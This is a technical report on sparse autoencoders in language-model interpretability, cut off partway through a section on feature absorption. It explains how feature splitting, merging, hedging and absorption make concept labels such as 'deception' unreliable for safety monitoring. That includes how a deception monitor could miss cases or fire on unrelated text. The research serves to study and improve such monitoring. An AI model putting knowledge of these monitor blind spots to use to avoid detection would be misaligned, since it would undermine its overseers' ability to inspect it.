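# Feature splitting, absorption and run-to-run variability in sparse autoencoders, and what they mean for concept labels

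## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and what does a feature label claim?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can recognise, called features. An SAE may have from a few hundred to tens of millions of features, and each can be given a short English label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "Arabic script" or "deception". The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks work internally. It interests people who work on AI safety because a labelled feature offers a way to monitor a model's internal activity without relying on the text it produces.

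The features an SAE learns depend on its size, settings and training text, and even on the random numbers used to start its training. So it is not obvious how much we can learn about the underlying model from a feature's label.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for that token, called an activation, which later layers build on. In some parts of the network, each number in the vector is the output of one neuron, so the natural way to interpret the vector would be neuron by neuron.

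Individual neurons mostly don't correspond to single concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic. The model also had no neuron for Arabic script. The closest candidate responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic was only a small part of that mixture.

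*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the explanation that most later work relies on. It combines two hypotheses. One is the linear representation hypothesis, that a model encodes a property of its input as a direction in the space of activations, and the strength of the property as a distance along that direction. When several properties are present, the activation is their sum, $a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots$, where each $w$ is a direction and each $a$ a strength. The standard example comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

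According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can also store more properties than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. If a model uses these directions, its properties interfere with each other, so the presence of one looks like the faint presence of others. This interference does little harm if each property is rare, because rare properties seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network with five properties to store in two dimensions. When the properties occurred often, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

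Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how much of their toy result would carry over to real networks. If real models do store features in superposition, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable, because there are more feature directions than neurons. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive contexts, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that fires for two.

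They also used the word "feature" for the property that a network encodes, and admitted that they could not define it satisfactorily. The word now commonly means a unit of a trained SAE as well, and mixing up the two meanings causes much confusion. In this report, a *feature* is a unit of the SAE, and a *represented property* is something that the model itself encodes and uses, regardless of which SAE is trained on the model. Whether a given feature matches a represented property is an open question in each case.

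### What an SAE computes, and what its user chooses

If both hypotheses hold, an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long unknown list. Mathematicians call the task of recovering that list sparse dictionary learning. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues independently applied an approximate version of it, the SAE, to language models.

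An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ with $n$ entries and computes a value for each of $m$ features, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of these values to zero. A feature with a value above zero is active, or fires, on that token. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the active features:

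$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation, in proportion to its value. The full set of features is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, $S$, penalizes using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without such a penalty, there would be infinitely many ways to rebuild an activation from more directions than it has dimensions. Neither term depends on human concepts or on what the model later does with the activation. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE could therefore, in theory, learn patterns in the training text that play no part in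 how the model works.

Before training starts, the user has to choose the size of the dictionary, among other things. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on their 512 neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The number of usable features does not necessarily grow in proportion to dictionary size. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

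Another choice is how sparse the code should be. The standard measure is L0, the average number of features active on one token. Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries all had an L0 below 300, and their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders with an L0 of roughly 35 to 44 on GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019.

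How an SAE achieves sparsity depends on the function $\sigma$, and three designs are common. The oldest combines ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the feature values. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but a count provides no usable gradient for training. The L1 penalty also shrinks the values of features that should be strongly active, which makes the reconstruction worse. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values for each token. This fixes L0 exactly, but gives every token the same number of features, however simple or complicated its context. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any value below it to zero. Its users cannot fix L0 in advance, so they have to search for the setting that produces the level they want.

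The features a dictionary learns also depend on its training text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) tested a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Over 10 million tokens of the RedPajama web corpus, 15% of the features never fired. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's own training data, only 1% never fired. In a dictionary of 16,000 features for the same model, a smaller share of features fired only rarely on RedPajama, which suggested to them that the larger dictionary had learned more features specific to its training set.

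The last setting is the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that two runs that differ only in their seed can produce quite different dictionaries.

Researchers have not agreed on a measure for choosing the best combination. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as a proxy for quality but said they had little confidence that it was the best proxy. Bricken and colleagues found no single measure that satisfied them, so they used several, including reading through the features to see whether they made sense.

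### How a feature gets its label

Training produces features that have numbers but no names. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, for example, is number 31,164,353. A person or a program has to connect each number to a concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a concept as a qualitative characteristic, expressed in words, that an input may or may not have.

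At this scale, language models write the labels. Paulo and colleagues describe a typical procedure. They run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature fires. For each feature, they select 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate it and mark which tokens it fired on and how strongly. They then ask a second language model (Llama 3.1 70B in their case) what the passages have in common, and its short answer becomes the label. They estimate that this costs about $200 for a million features.

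The label depends on which passages the second model is given. If it is given only the passages that activate the feature most strongly, it tends to write a narrow label that misses much of what else activates the feature. If the passages cover the whole range of strengths, the label is broader and can become too vague to mean anything. For example, nearly all the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. When Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), the strong activations matched the label well.

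The next step is to score the label. A *detection score* measures how well a language model can use the label to predict which of a set of fresh passages activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature, so guessing would score about 0.5. Labels for a dictionary of 32,000 features averaged 0.72, with a quarter below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. A label about adverbs of frequency such as "often" scored 0.94, and one that read "Punctuation marks" scored 0.49.

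An average of this kind combines two different errors. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports them separately for features of a small Llama model. Precision was 0.85, so the scorer was usually right when it predicted from the label that a feature would fire. Recall was 0.64, so the scorer missed more than a third of the cases in which the features did fire. The paper attributes this to writing labels from top-activating examples. Any score therefore partly reflects the labelling procedure. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) avoids this problem by leaving labels out and testing the activating passages directly. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) aims to improve the labels instead, using an AI agent that proposes several hypotheses about a feature, tests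 and refines them, and ranks the results.

### Three claims behind one word

Someone who reports a "deception" feature may mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest is a *detection claim*, that this direction fires on texts people would call deceptive. The scores above bear on this claim, which requires the feature to fire only on such texts and to fire on most of them. Bricken and colleagues tested both requirements for their Arabic feature, which is easy to check because Arabic has its own script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where it was strongly active. But in a random sample the feature missed five cases of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired on exactly those. Deceptive text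 has no distinctive script, so a detection claim about deception depends on someone's judgement of what counts as deceptive.

The stronger *use claim* is that the model encodes deception in this feature and uses it to produce its output. A feature's correlation with text cannot establish this. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs trained on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, still yield features with plausible automatic labels. Evidence for a use claim has to come from intervening in the model. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, and the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. Templeton and colleagues changed the values of features they had labelled with deception, bias and other safety concerns, and the model's output changed in line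 with the labels.

A label describes what a feature responds to, which may be a poor guide to what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, though no simple description fits the texts that activate it; its detection score was 0.6. Even showing that a model uses a feature as its concept of deception would not show that the model deceives anyone. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. For example, a model needs the concept to summarise a spy novel as much as to mislead a user.

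The strongest reading of the label is a *unit claim*, that deception is one of the units into which the model's representations divide. A feature could pass all the earlier tests without being such a unit, because its direction might be a blend of falsehood, concealment and bad intent that the model handles separately, or part of something broader that English has no word for.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, supply much of the reasoning behind these distinctions. They sort evidence by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from association, through the effects of interventions, to counterfactuals about a single case. They argue that evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. An automatic label with a good score is evidence on the lowest rung, association, because it predicts when a feature fires. A trained SAE, taken alone, is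 also evidence on that rung. It shows that one sparse set of directions reconstructs the activations well, but not whether a different set would do equally well. This matters most for the unit claim, because interventions can show that a direction has effects, but many nearby directions may have similar ones.

### Canonical units and the early hope

The unit claim presupposes what Leask and colleagues call *canonical units*, a hypothetical set of building blocks of a model's computation. The set is unique (no other such set exists), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). If an SAE recovered such a set, an accurate label on any of its features would name a true unit of the model.

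For a while, many researchers hoped for this. Elhage and colleagues thought that features seemed identifiable in this sense, because "cat" and "car" look like two features, whereas "cat plus car" looks like a mixture. They discussed a method that would "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". Paulo and Belrose recall Chris Olah of Anthropic suggesting in 2023 that a full list might let people verify that a model will never lie. The list would have to be complete, because one unlisted feature involved in lying would undo the guarantee. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model partly because it probably had fewer "true features", which a modest dictionary might cover. They said they were agnostic about whether models really consist of features or whether features are only a convenient description, but they leaned towards the first view after finding a close match for their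 Arabic feature in a second model trained from a different seed.

Paulo and Belrose, following an argument by Lewis Smith, observe that the hope rests on the assumption that there is a single objective way to divide up a network. Leask and colleagues have since found evidence against that assumption by comparing dictionaries of different sizes, and Paulo and Belrose have done so by comparing dictionaries trained with different random seeds.

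Many current uses of SAEs need only a weaker claim. Peng and colleagues accept that simpler methods have beaten SAEs at detecting or steering towards a concept chosen beforehand. Those results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAE research a lower priority. But Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are still good at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for, such as the themes that make people click on a news headline. A detection claim is enough for this purpose. The feature has to pick out a recognisable kind of headline, and it doesn't matter if another dictionary would have sorted the headlines differently. Peng and colleagues also count as successes some studies of how a model adds numbers or plans a line of verse, which need the use claim to hold as well.

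## Why do concepts split or merge when the dictionary changes size or sparsity?

Features can split or merge because both lower the training loss. In *feature splitting*, a small dictionary may have one feature for mathematical text, while a larger dictionary trained on the same activations may instead have one for algebra and another for geometry. In *feature merging*, a dictionary that has too few features, or can use too few of them at once, may combine the directions of several properties into one feature.

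### Why narrower features lower the loss

A small calculation shows why features tend to split. Suppose the activation on algebra is $m + a$ and the activation on geometry is $m + g$, where $m$ is a direction that all mathematical text shares, and $a$ and $g$ are specific to the two subjects. All three have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the two subjects are equally common. The best single feature for mathematics has the direction halfway between the two activations, $m + \tfrac{1}{2}(a + g)$, which leaves a squared error of ½ on every mathematical token. Two features with the directions $m + a$ and $m + g$ leave no error, and each token still needs only one of them, so splitting improves the reconstruction without reducing sparsity.

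A third solution has separate features for $m$, $a$ and $g$. It reconstructs everything perfectly and keeps a general feature for mathematics, so a person might prefer it. But each mathematical token needs two active features. If decoder directions have length one, the values of these features add up to 2, compared with about 1.4 with the two narrow features, so an L1 penalty favours the narrow pair.

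The same pressure can produce features for combinations of simpler concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that encodes three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and use only the "blue square" feature. This representation is sparser, but the nine features add no information to the original six.

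### The first split features

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published the first examples of feature splitting in language models, using dictionaries of different sizes that they trained in 2023. Leask and colleagues describe one of these examples. A smaller dictionary had a single feature for base64, a scheme for writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had one feature for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encoded ASCII text. Features that behave alike in dictionaries of different sizes also tend to have similar decoder directions, so a family like this one forms a cluster.

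In 2024, Templeton and colleagues also found that a larger dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent, as Leask and colleagues note. So a larger dictionary can both divide up what a smaller one captured and pick up things the smaller one missed.

These results could be read in two ways. If a large enough dictionary finds the model's true features, as Bricken and colleagues had conjectured, the single base64 feature combined three real properties, and the larger dictionary separated them. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites Demian Till's argument for the opposite reading: an SAE may create a "red triangle" feature, even though it already has features for "red" and "triangle", because this makes its code sparser. In that case, the broader features are closer to what the model represents than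 the narrower ones that larger dictionaries learn.

### Detecting a split with a probe

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured splitting using the first letter of a token, which has an undisputed correct answer. They looked for this property in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models.

They used a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one concept from a model's internal activity. A *k-sparse probe* can use only $k$ of the dictionary's features. To choose these features, they first trained a probe on all of them, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. They kept the $k$ features with the largest weights and trained an ordinary probe on those alone. For each $k$ from 1 to 15, they scored the probe by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between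 0 and 1.

A second feature should add very little if the first captures the whole concept, but if the concept has split, the second covers cases the first misses and F1 rises sharply. Chanin and colleagues counted a split whenever one more feature raised F1 by more than 0.03.

A dictionary of about 16,000 features with an L0 of 105 contained a clear case of splitting. As $k$ increased, F1 stayed roughly constant for the letter N but jumped between $k=1$ and $k=2$ for L. The dictionary had one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L", so neither feature alone detected "starts with L" well.

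Clear splits like this one raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1, and Chanin and colleagues chose the 0.03 threshold after looking at such cases. The number of splits depends on that threshold, so the trend across Gemma Scope is more informative than the count. Splits were more common in sparser dictionaries. Lowering L0 can therefore split a concept even when the dictionary stays the same size.

The test works only for a concept that someone has already defined and labelled. First letters are trivial to define and label, but the result for deception would depend on which kinds of deception the labelled passages included.

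### Stitching dictionaries together

To compare whole dictionaries without choosing a concept first, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and developed a method they call *SAE stitching*.

The basic step is to take one feature from a larger dictionary and add it to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature contains information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and it is called a *novel* feature. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the new feature adds it a second time, so it is called a *reconstruction* feature.

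Testing every combination would take too much computation, so they used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They counted a feature as novel if its cosine similarity to every decoder direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. For GPT-2 Small, this cutoff predicted fairly well whether adding the feature would help. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, the best cutoff was 0.4, so it has to be set separately for each model.

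In the dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 features (about 43%) fell below the cutoff when compared with the dictionary of 768. Adding these novel features to the smaller dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest relatives in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rose from 2.23 to 2.52.

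Some features would presumably lack a counterpart even in a dictionary of the same size, because training is not perfectly repeatable. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size and found that 94% of features had a close match, so retraining alone can't account for the 43%.

Adding reconstruction features duplicates information already in the smaller dictionary, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in instead. They linked every pair of features from the two dictionaries whose similarity exceeded the cutoff, which produced small connected groups. They then swapped each group as a whole, removing the old features and inserting the new ones. The swaps lowered L0 on average, as expected if the larger dictionary represented similar information with fewer active features. They could move step by step from the dictionary of 768 features to the one of 12,288 by adding the novel features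 and then swapping the rest.

In some groups, one old feature split into two narrower new ones. In others, a single new feature resembled several old ones, as a "blue square" feature would resemble both a "blue" feature and a "square" feature.

This is strong evidence that the smaller dictionaries leave out some information, rather than only describing the model's properties too coarsely. It is also hard to argue that the largest dictionary is complete, because the reconstruction error was still falling at the end of the range. It was 2.72 with 768 features, 1.21 with 49,152, and 1.14 with 98,304.

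### Taking features apart with a meta-SAE

Leask and colleagues used *meta-SAEs* to test whether the resemblance to several old features meant that large dictionaries contain compounds. A meta-SAE learns to rebuild the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. If a feature's direction is a sum of a few simpler directions that recur across the dictionary, the meta-SAE should find them.

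"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 features on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature GPT-2 dictionary, using about four meta-SAE features to rebuild each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein split into pieces for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A rugby feature split into sports, words that start with R, Ireland, and sports leagues. The pieces of a feature for the Android operating system included mobile phones and operating systems, but also Californian cities.

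To check whether the pieces were meaningful, they gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's pieces and asked it which of five features the pieces belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of a sample of 1,000 features, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The pieces also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each piece with the most similar direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. Many features in a large dictionary are therefore approximately combinations of features in a small one.

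This counts against the idea that SAE features are atomic, even where a label such as "Einstein" is accurate. But the pieces may not be basic units either. The user chooses a meta-SAE's size and sparsity, as with any SAE, and a larger one might combine "Germany" and "scientist" again. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the breakdown is partial. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found canonical units and are unsure whether any exist. Their experiments cover only two fairly small models, and they trained the meta-SAE on only one.

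### Merging in a dictionary that is too small

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso show that using a small dictionary to avoid compounds causes another problem, which they call *hedging*. When a dictionary has fewer features than the model has properties, some properties get no feature of their own. Ideally, the dictionary would ignore these properties, but parts of them leak into the features for other properties they tend to occur with.

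Their simplest test used synthetic activations with two properties and an SAE with just one feature. The first property was present in a quarter of the inputs. The result depended on how the second property was related to it:

- When the two were independent, the feature learned the first property cleanly.
- When the second property occurred only alongside the first, in a fifth of those cases, the feature mixed in some of the second, about a quarter as much as it had of the first.
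- When the second property was less likely to occur if the first was present, the feature mixed in a *negative* amount of it.

A positive correlation without a strict hierarchy also led to mixing, but a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented it. The penalty didn't affect negative mixing, because subtracting a property doesn't make the feature fire more often.

A feature merges two related properties because rebuilding both imperfectly gives a lower squared reconstruction error than rebuilding one perfectly and leaving out the other. For the two kinds of correlation without a strict hierarchy, adding a second feature let the SAE learn both properties correctly.

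The true features of a real model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues used an indirect test. If an old feature contains part of a missing property, giving that property its own feature should remove that part from the old one. They added 64 features to a trained dictionary and continued training it and an unmodified copy on the same text. They measured how far the old decoder directions had shifted along the new ones, and subtracted the shift along 64 random directions.

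Among dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, measured hedging was far stronger in the small ones, especially at 4,096 features and below, but it never reached zero. The small values in the largest dictionaries are harder to interpret, because even without hedging, features may drift more along directions that are common in the model's activity than along random ones.

For example, Chanin and colleagues added one feature to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to fire on links to CSS style sheets in web page code. Of the old features, the one that lost the most along the new feature's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such links but has other uses. A person would probably have labelled this old feature "rel attribute", with no reason to suspect that its direction also contained part of "style sheet".

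### Merging when L0 is too low

A dictionary can have enough features and still merge properties, if it can't use enough of them at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, work through an example with two properties. Suppose 40% of inputs are legal texts that don't concern crime, 40% are legal texts that do, and 20% are neither. "Legal" has direction $w_1$ and "criminal" has direction $w_2$, both with length one and at right angles. The dictionary has two features, but only one can be active on each input. Hold one of them fixed at $w_2$, and let the other be a mixture:

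$$d = \frac{\alpha\, w_1 + (1-\alpha)\, w_2}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the feature is a clean "legal" feature. It reconstructs the non-criminal texts perfectly but misses all of $w_2$ on criminal texts, a squared error of 1, so the average error is 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the feature is a blend, with an error of about 0.31 on the non-criminal texts and 0.08 on the criminal ones. Its average error is about 0.15, less than half that of the correct "legal" feature.

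If the other feature can change too, the error can fall to zero, with one feature for "legal" and another for the compound "legal and criminal", much like "blue square". This solution also has no separate feature for "criminal".

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for a simplified SAE and orthogonal properties. If some inputs contain more properties than the number of features the SAE can use at once, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training that starts there will move away from it. They saw this happen in a synthetic model with five properties, of which an average of two were present at a time. They started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8. Four of its features picked up part of the fifth property, which was correlated with all four. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative part.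 They suggest that a French poetry feature in a language model might similarly contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

Setting L0 too high also causes mixing, but it did less damage in synthetic tests. With 50 properties and an average of 11 present at a time, an L0 of 18 left many features correct, while an L0 of 5 affected every one. SAEs that started training with too low an L0 didn't fully recover when it was later raised to the correct value.

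This undermines a common way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower error at a given L0. In the synthetic model with an L0 of 5, a researcher using this method would choose the merged dictionary, which had an error of 2.73, over the correct one, which had an error of 4.88.

In a real model, nobody knows how many properties are present on an average token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore use an indirect measure, the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which rises when many features have absorbed parts of the same properties. In the synthetic models, this similarity was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and features were most useful for probing near that L0. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, they recommend an L0 of about 200 to 250. Most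 of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

They acknowledge that the measure is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one, because its minimum can be very broad. The best value may also differ between concepts. When Chanin and colleagues tested first letters in the same model, the cleanest features came from dictionaries with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. They warned against treating those figures as optimal, since the results varied from letter to letter. Although the SAE designs differed somewhat between the two studies, the difference in L0 suggests that a single value may be too low for some features and too high for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this happened in a dictionary with an L0 of 750, where some features seemed to have become cleaner while others had become more mixed.

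Their result also complicates the meta-SAE findings, which came from a dictionary with an L0 of around 40. Nobody has established that this is too low for GPT-2 Small, but if it is, the sparsity setting may have produced some of the compounds, and a larger dictionary with a higher L0 might contain fewer of them.

### What happens to a "deception" feature

People use the word "deception" for several things, including lying, bluffing at cards, and the behaviour of liars in fiction. If a small dictionary has one "deception" feature that fires on all three, and a larger one has a separate feature for each, it is unclear which of these features should keep the name.

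Suppose a "deception" feature splits into features for lying, bluffing and fiction about liars. If we match the old feature to the new one with the closest decoder direction, the result depends on how common each kind of deception is in the training text. For example, assume that the three new directions share one component, that each also has its own component of the same size, and that all these components are at right angles. Assume also that the old direction is the average of the three, weighted by frequency. If 70% of the relevant passages are fiction about liars, 20% are lies and 10% are bluffs, the old feature has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the fiction feature, 0.68 with the lying feature and 0.63 with the bluffing feature. With the cutoff of 0.7 that Leask and colleagues used for GPT-2 Small, "fiction about liars" would count as the continuation of "deception", while "lying"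 and "bluffing" would count as novel.

These proportions are invented, but the problem is not specific to them. The closest match will tend to be the most common kind of deception in the training text, which may not be the kind a safety monitor is supposed to catch.

Relying on the labels doesn't solve the problem. A language model that labels the three new features receives different passages for each, and may label them "characters who lie", "false statements" and "poker strategy". A search for "deception" could then find nothing, even though the larger dictionary distinguishes kinds of deception better than the small one.

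Merging causes a different problem, in which the feature keeps its label but its meaning shifts. In a small or very sparse dictionary, a "deception" feature might also contain part of "secrecy" or "crime", which often occur with deception. It would then respond somewhat to an honest discussion of a burglary. It might also contain a negative component of a property that rarely occurs with deception, such as computer code. The feature would then respond less to a lie in a code comment than to the same lie in a novel.

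Interventions on a merged feature are also hard to interpret, because strengthening the feature strengthens everything in the mixture. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that this can include combinations that never occur in the model's training, and that the negative of a property's direction may not correspond to any valid concept. They suspect this explains some of the disappointing results from steering models with SAE features.

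### When splitting is harmless

Other cases of splitting can look much less worrying. Chanin and colleagues say that splitting "starts with L" into uppercase and lowercase features is not necessarily a problem, because both are easy to identify. Some tasks call for a single feature, while others benefit from the distinction. Similarly, someone studying how a model handles fiction would find it useful to have "fiction about liars" separate from "lying".

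A split is harmless if the narrower features together still cover everything the broad feature covered and the user can find them all. A k-sparse probe can check both for a concept with labelled examples. If two or three features together detect the concept about as well as a probe trained directly on the model's activations, the split only gives the user some extra work. If their F1 stays well below that probe's even with many features, some cases are missing. One possible reason is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some of its cases because a narrower feature now includes its direction.

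Splitting also matters more for removing a concept from a model than for monitoring it. A monitor can watch three features as easily as one if its designer knows about all three, but when a user removes a concept, any piece they overlook stays in the model. Leask and colleagues tested concept removal on two datasets by deleting up to 50 features for one class of text and checking whether classifiers for that class got worse while classifiers for other classes did not. Scores tended to fall as the dictionary grew, though not at every step, which would make sense if larger dictionaries spread a concept over more features.

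When they tested how well a single feature could detect a known concept, they found no consistent relationship with dictionary size. The best size depended on the dataset. They advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is reasonable for sorting texts by language or reviews by sentiment, because labelled examples show which dictionary does best. Choosing a size is much harder for a concept such as deception, where good labelled examples are scarce.

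## Why does a feature fail to fire on cases its label covers?

When a feature splits, narrower features replace it. In *feature absorption*, the general feature remains but doesn't fire on some of the cases its label covers, because a narrower feature fires on them and includes the general feature's direction. For example, a feature labelled "animals" might fire on cats, horses and snakes but not on dogs, because the dictionary also has a "dog" feature that includes the "animal" direction.

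### How sparsity rewards the gap

Suppose 10% of tokens refer to animals, including 2% that refer to dogs. The model encodes "animal" and "dog" as directions $w_1$ and $w_2$, which are unit vectors at right angles to each other. The activation is $w_1 + w_2$ on a dog token and $w_1$ on any other animal token. If each property has its own feature, both features fire on dog tokens, so the average number of active features per token is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12.

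If the dog feature's decoder direction instead points along $w_1 + w_2$, and the animal feature's encoder is changed so that it doesn't fire on dogs, every animal token needs only one feature and the average falls to 0.10. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the animal feature misses a fifth of its cases. An L1 penalty also favours this solution, as it did with the algebra and geometry features, because with decoder directions of length one, the sum of the feature values on a dog token falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41.

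Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss also falls at every step along the way. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of $w_1$ that the dog feature has taken over. The animal feature's encoder reads along $w_1 - \delta w_2$, so its value on a dog token is $1 - \delta$. The dog feature adds $w_2 + \delta w_1$, which makes up the difference exactly. In this example, the average sum of feature values is

$$0.02\,(2 - \delta) + 0.08 = 0.12 - 0.02\,\delta$$

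so more absorption always means a smaller penalty. Their proof lets decoder directions change length. If the length stays at one, the cost of a dog token is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which also falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. The proof compares only dictionaries of this form, so it explains why training would move towards absorption, but not how far it will go in a real model.

The animal feature's decoder direction is still exactly $w_1$. The gap is entirely in the encoder, so anyone who inspects only the decoder direction won't detect it.

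Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training small SAEs on synthetic activations with four properties, the first present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the properties were independent, the SAE learned one clean feature for each. When the second property occurred only alongside the first, the first feature stopped firing wherever the second property was present. The features for the other two properties stayed clean.

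Absorption can also be partial. A feature that carries two directions adds them in a fixed ratio, so it can't represent changes in their relative strength. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general property, the general feature sometimes fired weakly as a correction. Its value was 0.22 instead of 1 when both properties had full strength, and zero when the general property's strength fell to 0.75. In another test, the narrow property appeared without the general one 5% of the time. The general feature still fired when both were present, but only at 0.67.

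Removing the L1 penalty doesn't prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues also found it in BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features per token across a batch. Absorption leaves one feature inactive, so another can fire in its place, which lowers the reconstruction error.

### The missing word "short"

Chanin and colleagues discovered absorption in the same first-letter experiments where they found the split between lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". A language model receives each token as a single unit, without its spelling, so it has to learn the token's first letter during training. Gemma 2 2B identifies first letters well, even for long tokens.

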